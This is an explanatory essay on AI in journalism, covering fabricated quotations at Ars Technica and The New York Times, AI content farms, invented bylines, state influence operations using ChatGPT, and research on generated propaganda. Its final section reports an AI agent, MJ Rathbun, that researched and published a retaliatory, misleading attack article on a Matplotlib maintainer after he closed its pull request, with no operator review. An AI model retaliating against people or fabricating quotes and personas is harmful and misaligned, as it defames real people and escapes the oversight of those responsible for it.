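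Ars Technica took the article down the same day, a Friday, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* instead dates the removal to February 15, when editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published a note about it. Fisher apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site's rules already banned AI-generated material except as a clearly labelled demonstration.

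Before Ars Technica had explained anything, Shambaugh guessed that its writers had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to fetch quotations or write the whole article. His blog blocks AI agents from collecting its text, so he supposed that the tool had made up plausible quotations when it could not open the page.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who wrote the article with Kyle Orland, gave a different explanation. In a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he said he had been working from bed with a fever and very little sleep. According to the longer excerpt in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, Edwards was adding material from a new post by Shambaugh to a draft and tried an experimental AI tool that was supposed to extract passages word for word. The tool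 would not process the post because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and mistook the resulting paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. He said that he and Orland had written the article themselves and that Orland had no part in the mistake. Ars Technica had dismissed Edwards by the end of the month.

Edwards's explanation is more likely to be right than Shambaugh's guess, since Edwards was there and his account does little to excuse him. If he is right, blocking AI agents had nothing to do with the error, because ChatGPT had been given the whole post. That would also fit the results of Hagar and colleagues, whose tools sometimes made up quotations even though they had the source documents.

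Edwards could have searched the blog post for each quoted sentence before pasting it into the draft, which would have taken seconds. An editor could have done the same later, and so could Orland, although reporters who share a byline usually trust each other's quotations. Pixel Envy reasonably asks whether anyone at the site compares quotations with their sources before publication. An email asking Shambaugh for comment might also have revealed the problem.

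### A summary in quotation marks

Two months later The New York Times made a similar mistake. On April 14, 2026, its Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The article attributed the remark to a March speech, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The article also appeared in print, and the Times did not correct the online version until May 1.

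According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that the tool had presented as a quotation. The corrected article quotes a speech he gave in April, in which he did not use the word "turncoats". The editors add that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

The reporter could have caught it by looking for the sentence in a recording or transcript of the speech, and an editor could have asked to see one. This is more work than searching a blog post, and there was less reason to be suspicious, because an opposition leader might well call defectors turncoats.

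Plausible quotations can survive heavy editing because an editor can improve a sentence several times without checking whether the person it names ever said it. Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI, *The Future of Truth*, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and still came out in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotations. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that dead links and false reference numbers were easy to spot, while some of the errors that read smoothly got through.

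### Is it reckless to publish generated text unchecked?

To be reckless is to know of a serious risk to other people and take it without a good reason. American defamation law has its own, narrower test of recklessness, but the word also makes an ordinary moral criticism. The argument that it applies to anyone who publishes generated text unchecked has four premises:

1. Language models sometimes produce false and damaging statements about real people.
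2. The people who publish generated text know this.
3. They could catch most of these statements at a reasonable cost by checking.
4. It is reckless to take a known risk of serious harm that one could avoid at a reasonable cost.

The Fanning and Wagstaffe cases show that models produce such statements, but the risk from a single article may be very small. At the lowest rate that Kochelka and colleagues found, 0.6%, a site publishing a thousand articles a day would average about six that contained something unsupported, and only about one day in 400 would pass without any. Most such mistakes harm nobody, though, and a site that covers restaurant openings takes a much smaller risk than one that covers murder trials.

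Publishers often know about the risk. NewsBreak, an American news app, published an article about a Christmas Day murder in Bridgeton, New Jersey, and the local police called the story "entirely false". According to Boing Boing's *AI generated article hallucinates Christmas Day murder in small New Jersey town* (2024), a notice at the bottom of the article warned that the text "may contain errors" and told readers to verify critical information elsewhere. A publisher that prints such a notice cannot claim it was unaware of the risk. Chahal could not claim that either, because his staff had told him about the complaints.

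If Edwards's account is true, he thought he was copying Shambaugh's words and did not know he was publishing generated text. He was careless, especially for someone who wrote about AI for a living, but he did not knowingly take the risk. The reporter who misquoted Poilievre falls somewhere between Edwards and Chahal. The editors' note implies that the reporter knew the remark came from an AI tool, but it doesn't make clear whether they realized the tool might have added the quotation marks.

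Each check takes little time, but it is less clear that all of them together do. Chen defended Hoodline by saying that it brings local stories to places with no other local news. If an editor had to verify every article, the site would publish fewer of them, and some readers would lose their only news about a new shop or a road closure. That would be a real loss, but it doesn't justify publishing an unchecked murder charge. An outlet that doesn't have time to verify the charge can leave it out.

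Checking also fails more often than the argument assumes. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper, used an AI tool belonging to its owner, McClatchy, to produce a new version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against a congressman. The original reporters reviewed the new version but, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), missed a sentence that mixed up the experiences of different women. McClatchy maintains that the sentence was only unclear about which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. Few people could have known the facts better than these reporters. Catching such a sentence reliably would require comparing every claim with the reporters' notes, which takes much more work than reading the article through.

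The usual reply to the argument is that newsrooms have always relied on fallible sources and tools. They print police statements and news agency copy without repeating the work behind them, and the AP publishes most of its automated earnings stories without anyone reading them first. Human reporters also report murders that never happened. Kennedy's *A murder that didn't happen* describes how the Mid Hudson News, a small digital outlet in New York State, reported a fatal shooting in Newburgh that had not taken place. Older software made embarrassing mistakes too. Readers blamed AI for a garbled obituary of a basketball player on MSN, but Scientific American attributes the text to a cruder algorithm.

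The false shooting and the garbled obituary show only that unchecked publication went wrong before language models, which does not excuse it. Kennedy's complaint about the Mid Hudson News is that it didn't check. The comparison with agency copy is better, but a language model writing freely about crime lacks the protections that come with agency copy, police statements and the AP's earnings templates. A newspaper relies on an agency because the agency has a long record of accuracy and employs reporters who can say where a quotation came from. If the agency made up a quotation every week, the newspaper would cancel the contract. A police statement is published with the words "police said", so readers know whose claim it is. The AP's earnings templates cannot produce an accusation of a crime.

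Publishing generated text without checking it first is not always reckless. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model policy from an American journalism institute, allows chatbot responses that no person has reviewed in advance, provided the chatbot has clear safeguards, is trained on verified material, and editors regularly monitor it. A chatbot that answers questions about polling stations from an official list could reasonably meet those conditions.

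A narrower version of the argument holds. It is reckless to publish text that one knows a language model wrote without checking what it says about the conduct of a named or recognisable person, or any quotations it attributes to them. Readers take quotation marks to mean that someone saw or heard the exact words, so a plausible guess is never acceptable inside them. BNN's handling of the Fanning story was reckless by this standard, because Chahal had let the site publish more stories than its staff could check and knew that mistakes were getting through. Hoodline's murder story was also reckless if Chen's editors were not reading the articles. If an editor did read and approve it, the mistake was ordinary negligence, of a kind that newspapers committed long before they used software.

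## Fake news outlets and invented reporters

A deceptive article can mislead readers about events, as Hoodline's murder story did, or about its source, meaning who wrote it, who commissioned it or what kind of organisation published it. Readers can be misled about the source even when every sentence is true. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, draws this distinction in discussing an Iranian operation that placed opinion columns under made-up names. A column could make a legitimate criticism of American policy and still hide who was behind it.

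A false byline can mislead readers even when every fact in the article is correct, because readers use the source to judge whatever they cannot check, which is usually most of the article. For example, a column might argue that sanctions against a country have emptied its hospitals of medicine. Readers who believe that an independent American journalist wrote it will expect the writer to mention any evidence that the country's own government was hoarding the medicine. If they knew that the government had commissioned the column, they would wonder what the writer had left out.

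An invented reporter has a false biography and no real person behind it whom readers could question. Pen names and missing bylines don't have to deceive anyone. Readers of the Federalist Papers in 1787 could tell that "Publius" was a pen name, and The Economist, which prints most of its articles without bylines, still takes responsibility for them. When a speechwriter drafts a politician's column, the politician has approved the words and can take the blame for them. A dissident who invents a biography for safety does deceive readers, perhaps with good reason, but an editor who knows the dissident's identity can at least vouch for the work.

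Language models are useful for deceiving readers about the source of a story. A convincing outlet needs a steady supply of articles, and a convincing reporter a body of past work, which people previously had to write themselves.

### AI content farms

An AI content farm is a website that publishes large amounts of generated text as news, with little human checking and usually no disclosure. The best-known count of these sites comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news outlets. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, give the company's four criteria:

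- there is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content;
- there is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight;
- an average reader could assume from the site's presentation that people write it;
- the site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

A site qualifies by meeting all four criteria, none of which concerns accuracy, so the list identifies sites that deceive readers about the source of their content. Many of these sites also publish falsehoods. Sadeghi and colleagues write that content farms often originate false claims about brands, public health, politicians and celebrities.

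Some AI-written sites are identifiable by a chatbot's error message published in the middle of an article, but this method misses any site whose owner deletes such messages. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced a faster method. Software from Pangram Labs, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text, first flags sites with a substantial share of apparently generated content. NewsGuard's analysts then review the results and remove false positives. They will not see a content farm that the software has missed unless they come across it in some other way.

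The announcement lists only three of the four criteria, leaving out the one about human oversight. A local paper whose editor carefully reads every generated article but never tells readers about the AI would therefore count as a content farm under the shorter list but not under the full one. NewsGuard gives the same total, 3,006 sites, with both lists, so it is unclear how many of the sites meet all four criteria.

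NewsGuard first counted 49 sites, in May 2023. By March 2026 it had found 3,006 in 16 languages, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month, compared with an average of about 87 a month over the whole period. If the faster rate has continued, the total passed 5,000 between July and early October 2026. Part of the acceleration may come from better searching, since software can examine far more sites than analysts looking for stray error messages. The count also doesn't measure readership, and many of the sites may have hardly any readers.

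NewsGuard and Pangram both have a commercial interest in these figures. NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers, who can use it through ad-buying platforms such as The Trade Desk to keep their ads off the sites, and Pangram sells the detection software. Both products look more valuable if the problem is large and growing. That doesn't justify dismissing the count, but it is a good reason to want a second one from someone without a financial interest. NewsGuard publishes its criteria, which makes its count easier to check, but outsiders have to ask the company for the full list of sites.

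These sites earn most of their income from programmatic advertising, in which software places advertisements on web pages without anyone at the advertiser choosing the site. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. The story was false, because Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, but the page carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies. In an earlier investigation, NewsGuard found 141 well-known brands advertising on content farms over two months.

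The business works without many readers because generated articles cost so little. At the prices assumed earlier, a generated article costs less than one cent and a freelance writer's article costs $20. If advertisements bring in $2 per thousand page views, the generated article pays for itself within about five views, while the freelancer's needs 10,000. Half an hour of checking at $15 an hour would cost $7.50, which is the advertising income from 3,750 views. A site owner who cares only about advertising income therefore has a reason to publish as many articles as possible and check none of them.

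### Brown Brothers Media

Articles on a new website are hard to find because the site has no reputation with readers or search engines. Brown Brothers Media gets around this by buying publications that already have one. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how the company, run by Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, bought outlets known for subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled them with generated articles to attract visitors from Google and other platforms. The reporters counted many thousands of these articles a month.

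Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company had dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted AI. A few months later, Justin Brown posted a video saying that writers should be "scared right now", without mentioning his own company's cuts. The reporters also found fake writers and plagiarism on the sites. When they started asking questions, the company began deleting large amounts of content.

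In 2025 the company announced that its network had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot easily verify. At the assumed $2 per thousand views, that much traffic would bring in about $100,000 a month.

An owner is entitled to replace a publication's staff, but publishing new articles under the names of people who do not exist deceives readers. The familiar title and the apparent human author both give false assurance to readers who remember the old publication, so even an entirely accurate article about a rocket launch could mislead them about who produced it.

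Others had tried something similar with abandoned websites. The Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarises reporting for Wired on an entrepreneur in Serbia who ran more than 2,000 such sites, including the former addresses of the much-loved blog The Hairpin and the well-known Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily. The Brown brothers' method costs more because they have to buy a publication from its owner, but the publication still has readers.

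### Reporters who do not exist

AdVon, a company that supplied product recommendations to publishers including Sports Illustrated, published articles under the names of invented writers and often used the same writer for several publications, according to the text of a Futurism investigation on downes.ca. The photograph of one of these writers, "Damon Ward", was for sale on a site for AI-generated portraits. In an AdVon training video, a manager opened an article on yoga mats under Ward's name, and the field for the article's source read "AI".

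"Margaux Blanchard" was a more ambitious invention than Sports Illustrated's product reviewers, because she offered reported stories to editors who knew nothing about the deception. In 2025 Wired published her article about couples who held their weddings inside the video game Minecraft, and Business Insider published two personal essays under her name. She then pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, editor of the new magazine Dispatch, about a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly practised on staged deaths, but Furedi could find no trace of the town. Wired and Business Insider removed the articles, and nobody could find the wedding officiant quoted in Wired's article.

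An invented reporter cannot interview anyone, so the quotations in her stories must come from other people's work or from whoever is behind the byline, or else be made up. Reported stories under an invented name therefore tend to include false events too. A fictitious columnist can rely on published facts, because opinion columns don't need interviews.

Blanchard gave herself away at Wired when she could not supply the details its payment system required. The magazine later admitted that the story had not gone through a proper fact-check. An invoice in another name also raised suspicions about the fake columnist at the Mississippi Free Press. In both cases, the outlet in effect first needed the writer's real identity to make a payment, after the article was already online. A video call with every new contributor would move that check to before publication and take perhaps ten minutes. Asking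 for payment details at the start would help against people who want the fee, but a government that wants to influence readers can turn it down.

### Seven columnists with an Iranian operator

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users had invented seven journalists. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Bogus Bylines". Most of the journalists were supposedly American freelancers interested in international affairs and human rights. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

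According to Mina, the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to check the draft against an outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT then wrote the email pitching the article to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", who had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook. An editor who searched for his name would have found earlier articles and several profiles that seemed to confirm one another.

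People supplied the drafts, so a language model may not have written most of any given column. The operators seem to have needed it for fluent English, matching each outlet's house style and the tedious work of pitching. OpenAI judged that the operation closely resembled complex ones from before AI and used AI "to make some of the workflows easier" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

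The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, received a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and suitable for his readers, and he did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice was unaware of the deception and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Mina also mentions Hoskins articles on Daily Kos, which said they had appeared on its community platform, where users can publish without the editorial scrutiny staff writers receive. Readers who saw the name in both places could easily have taken one publication as confirmation of the other.

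Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that "Michael Harrison" had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August. The account's public transparency information had placed it in Iran, and X showed that his account there connected through a West Asian version of its Android app. These details are independent of OpenAI's private records and support its conclusion about where the operation was based, although a determined operator could have faked them. The operators wrote most of their prompts in Persian and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI did not name the people or organisation responsible.

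The same report describes a Russian operation that hid its source without relying on generated articles. Its operators set up a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center and recruited local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees did original research in good faith and produced most of what the centre published. But the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, some of which circulated widely enough to prompt official denials.

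Imitating a real person can damage that person's reputation, a harm that doesn't arise with an invented one such as "Hoskins". In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, described an operator who had given Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. People then exchanged messages with the imitation, believing they were talking to a person. The activist could lose the trust of people he knew over messages he never sent.

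### Imitation local newspapers

John Mark Dougan is a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who moved to Moscow in 2016. In 2024 reporters and researchers, including those at NewsGuard, linked him to a network of more than 160 websites made to look like local newspapers, with names such as the Chicago Chronicle and the Miami Chronicle. He denied involvement. Americans tend to trust local papers more than national ones, and hundreds of real local papers have closed, so an unfamiliar title may not look suspicious.

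Researchers know most about DC Weekly, which the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) describe the site as having a professional template, fictional journalists and constantly updated articles, nearly all taken from other outlets. The operators placed more than a dozen invented stories among these articles, mostly about corruption in Ukraine.

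The best-known invented story was that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, had bought luxury yachts, which implied that he was stealing public money during a war. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, as did members of the US Congress. DC Weekly made the claim look like American news. Readers might have ignored an anonymous post about yachts, but DC Weekly looked like a Washington newspaper and carried thousands of ordinary articles, so a link to it made the claim appear to come from a respectable source. Wack and colleagues call this process "narrative laundering".

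The evidence that the operators used AI is unusually direct. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster, often replacing the original outlet's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but articles often had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere that day. Some articles also included the model's notes about its instructions. According to one, the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Other notes contained a score for a story's importance, 75 in two cases, and a short explanation, so the operators apparently also used a model to choose which articles to rewrite.

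A note in an article from the first day identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-3. Language models are often wrong about which model they are, so the note is better evidence that the operators used a language model than that they used GPT-3. The leaked notes also come from the rewritten news published around the invented stories, so they do not show that a model generated the story about Zelenskyy's yachts. A person may well have made up that story and used AI to produce the articles around it.

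Exposure did the operators little harm. Within months, several similar sites appeared, claiming to be outlets from other American cities. By March 2026, NewsGuard had linked 358 content farms to the wider pro-Russian operation, which researchers call Storm-1516. Many of the farms posed as local papers in the United States and Europe.

People without government backing can also set up such a site. Jack Brewster, a Wall Street Journal reporter, paid a freelancer $105 for an automated site about Ohio politics that favoured Bernie Moreno, the Republican Senate candidate, over Sherrod Brown, the Democratic incumbent. According to 404 Media, the site followed its instructions so literally that it inserted praise for Moreno into sports reports and obituaries. The site shows how little the basic technology cost in 2024, though few readers would have mistaken it for a newspaper. A better model would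 probably have kept the praise out of the obituaries.

### What DC Weekly gained from AI

DC Weekly began using AI on a known date, so Wack and colleagues could compare its output before and after. They analysed 22,889 articles posted from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI as it had before. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

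Output rose although copying an article takes even less effort than having a model rewrite it. Wack and colleagues suggest that AI also saved time in choosing stories. It gave the operators more material to choose from as well. Copying had restricted them to outlets that already shared their opinions. With a model, they could make a neutral report from a mainstream outlet hostile to NATO, or translate a Russian report into English. They began to draw heavily on Fox News and Russian state media.

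The researchers also concluded that the site's range of topics broadened, because the average entropy of its articles rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They calculated entropy as minus the sum of *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of an article that belongs to each of 28 topics. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article is spread more evenly over several. The average therefore measures how mixed the individual articles were, not how many topics the site covered. A site that published single-topic articles on all 28 topics would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence that the site broadened.

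A second measure used a computer program to score how strongly each article matched a description such as "The text mentions guns." Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, during this period, and war reports often mention guns. The increases remained sizeable after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but two months with such different news are hard to compare.

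In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues then showed people articles from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones, and respondents found the site no less credible, even though the operators were now publishing more than twice as much. The researchers could not rule out that the operators also hired staff or reorganised their work that September, and results from a single site may not hold for other propagandists.

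### How persuasive generated propaganda is

The earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), compared real propaganda with articles generated by GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The team took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably by Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three versions of each article, 18 in all.

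In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. They summarised each article's main point in a sentence, such as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". Each person first rated how far they agreed with four of these sentences without having read anything on those subjects. They then read articles on the other two subjects and rated their agreement with the matching sentences. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

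| What respondents had read | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Edited prompts, best of three articles on each subject | 52.7% |

Reading a GPT-3 article raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 points for the original. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance after a person discarded the two articles that did not make the intended claim. Correcting the clumsy English in the prompts had a similar effect.

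The last row of the table is less convincing than the others. Goldstein and colleagues used the respondents' answers to identify the best article on each subject. Even if three articles are equally good, one will score highest by luck, and choosing it afterwards makes the result look better than it would with a new group of readers. A propagandist would also need to know which article was best before publishing it. Large campaigns could test articles on a sample of readers, as advertisers do, but a person who wrote the prompt and guessed might do no better than chance.

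The main comparison does not have this problem, and it probably understates what current models can do. GPT-3 is several generations old, and Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the original propaganda on trustworthiness and writing quality, but the human standard was low, since only 38.7% of respondents found the originals trustworthy.

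The respondents may only have been reporting what they had just read. Most Americans have no settled opinion on whether Saudi Arabia offered money for a border wall. After reading an article that says it did, with nothing to contradict it, agreeing is reasonable even for someone who would soon forget the matter. This applies equally to the human-written propaganda, so the comparison between the two still holds. But it weakens the idea that either would change people's opinions on subjects they already care about, such as abortion or immigration. The researchers collected the answers during the same survey and then told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect would have lasted.

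Later research has examined repetition and conversation. People tend to find a claim more believable after meeting it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines campaigns that use a language model to reword a message instead of posting identical copies. The varied wording may make the posts look like the work of many separate people rather than a campaign. Goldstein and colleagues had raised the same possibility for articles. Varied wording would also make a campaign harder to detect.

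Conversations with AI can also change political opinions. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* summarises experiments around the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which short conversations with a model shifted people's preferences between candidates by more than video advertisements typically do. The models were less persuasive when researchers told them to avoid factual claims. That finding may apply to articles, which can also present apparent evidence. But a fake newspaper such as DC Weekly cannot answer a reader's particular objections as a model in a conversation can, so the experiments do not show how large its effects are.

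### From survey answers to real readers

Survey participants are all given the article and most read it, but almost nobody online comes across a given article, and those who do may read only the headline. If an article raises agreement by 19 percentage points among its readers, and 200 people read it, it persuades about 38 of them, at least for a few minutes. Finding more readers would matter much more than making the article slightly more persuasive.

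Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the text in front of people in a way that seems credible. The record of early operations supports his view. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reported no sign that the operation's generated content, some of it about the American presidential campaign, had reached a meaningful audience. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) argues that owners can make fake news sites more convincing, but that each improvement takes human work and brings a smaller return.

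The operators of "Bogus Bylines" dealt with the problem of finding readers by placing columns in outlets that already had an audience. Their generated social media comments got few likes or replies, but one outlet that ran their columns had nearly two million Facebook followers. Unless someone shared it, a column could have reached at most that many people through the outlet's page. It probably reached far fewer, since a post normally reaches only a fraction of a page's followers. Nobody has published figures for how many people read a column or changed their minds.

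Reaching a large audience does not prove that a disinformation campaign worked. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Russian campaign around the 2016 American election, in which 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week. The campaign reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about whether it had any concrete effect. A far smaller staff could now use a language model to do much of the writing for that campaign, but the organisers still would not know whether it had changed any votes.

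The yacht story is the most likely to have had real influence because it reached legislators who vote on aid to Ukraine, and persuading a few of them may matter more than persuading thousands of other readers. However, the legislators who repeated it may have already opposed the aid and welcomed another argument against it. To find out whether the story changed anything, researchers would have to compare people who happened to see it with similar people who did not, and track what both groups said and did afterwards. Social media companies hold the records of who saw the story, but outside researchers can rarely get them.

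## The attack article an AI agent published about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking the programmer Scott Shambaugh. According to the agent's operator, no person chose him as the target or read the article before it went online. At DC Weekly, by contrast, the people behind the site used a language model to rewrite news for a purpose they had chosen.

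If the operator is telling the truth, the article on MJ Rathbun's blog was published autonomously, meaning that a program made it public without any person choosing its subject or approving its wording. The AP's automated earnings stories don't meet this definition, even when nobody reviews them before publication, because editors chose their subjects and sentences in advance.

### From a closed pull request to an apology

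Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review proposed code changes, called pull requests, and either merge them into the project or close them. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor proposals, so Matplotlib required a human to be involved in every new piece of code and be able to show that they understood it.

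On February 10, MJ Rathbun opened a pull request on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in a few places. The opening text, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, reports speed gains of 36% in one test (from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds) and 24% in another. It cites the issue, where the maintainers had described the task, as the source of both figures. Shambaugh had written the issue and run the measurements himself, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers were keeping the task for a beginner who wanted to learn how to contribute.

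Shambaugh closed the request. In a comment quoted by DeepakNess, he wrote that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, according to its website, and that the issue was for human contributors. About half an hour later, the agent replied with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" and a link to an article on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post on the blog, lists the steps in between. The agent had searched GitHub for Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven merged performance improvements. It then wrote what the post calls a "scathing blog post", published it and linked to it from the closed request. This part of the list is headed "Counterattack". The lessons at the end include "Research is weaponizable", and the obstacles include a mistyped link that the agent had to delete and repost.

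The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. Willison (2026) noticed that the agent was still working on other open-source projects and blogging about them. The maintainers had looked at the proposed change again and decided that they would not have merged it from anyone, because the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines. On February 13, Ars Technica published its article about the affair, which contained invented quotations.

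### Facts, guesses and insults

The attack article was about 1,100 words long and combined several kinds of statement. The examples below come from it and from the agent's second post.

| Kind of statement | Example | How it stands up |
|---|---|---|
| True and checkable | Shambaugh closed the request without a technical review | His closing comment gives no technical reason |
| False or misleading, and checkable | He decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors" | The project had a rule requiring human involvement, and had set this task aside for beginners |
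| Guess about motive | The agent's work "threatened him", and he acted out of insecurity | The article offers no evidence of what he felt |
| Value judgement | He is a gatekeeper protecting a "little fiefdom" | No record could prove or disprove it |

The second example is debatable. A rule that requires a human does in practice exclude an agent working alone, and Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now explicitly bars bots and agents from opening pull requests or posting comments. But the February article presented the project's policy as one man's personal decision and left out the reason for it. Shambaugh says it also presented hallucinated details as fact.

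These statements did damage mainly in combination, because the article used the facts as apparent proof of the motive. It argued that Shambaugh must have been afraid of the competition, since he had got his own 25% speed-up merged and had turned down one of 36%. Nobody would have thought less of him if the article had reported only that he closed a request to save the task for a beginner, and readers would have taken the claim that he was insecure, on its own, as an insult from a stranger.

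That comparison fails because Shambaugh had found and measured the 36% improvement himself, then left it for somebody else to take the credit. This doesn't prove that he had no fear of AI, but it is odd behaviour for a man guarding his position as the project's expert on speed. The pull request cited the issue as the source of the figure, so the agent had the relevant page but didn't use it in the attack.

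A guess about motive is also hard for the target to rebut. Shambaugh could link to the contribution rules to correct the claim about policy, but he has no document showing that he did not feel threatened, and some readers would take a long denial as a sign that he did.

### The agent's instructions

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers with little supervision. Each OpenClaw agent has a "soul document", a text file in plain English that describes its personality. The agent reads the file at the start of every session and is allowed to change it.

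The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. It had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

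In an account of the daily routine that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes telling the agent to set itself scheduled reminders to look for projects, fix bugs, open pull requests and answer comments. The operator also told it to build a website and blog often, so that the operator could read about its work there instead of receiving messages. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

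The operator denies ordering the attack article or reading it before publication. One of the denials is missing a "not", so it reads as an admission that the operator told the agent what to say, but the context makes it fairly clear that this is a slip. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

Even if all this is true, the operator did more than fail to pay attention. The operator told the agent to stop asking what to do about comments, and so gave up chances to stop it.

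The soul document called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to support free speech and not to "stand down" when it was right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it said not to be an asshole or leak private information, and that everything else was "fair game". It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks, known as jailbreaking, that people use to get models past their safety training.

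The article broke the first part of that rule by most people's standards. But the file also had several sentences in favour of fighting back. A setting that held every blog post until the operator approved it would have stopped the article, whatever was in the soul document. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog made much the same point, that all the agent's safety rules were in the personality file and there were no other safeguards.

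### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh considered three ways in which the article could have come about and gave each a probability:

1. The agent wrote and published it without the operator's instruction, review or approval (75%).
2. The operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved (20%).
3. There was no agent at work, and a person wrote the article or produced it in an ordinary chat session (5%).

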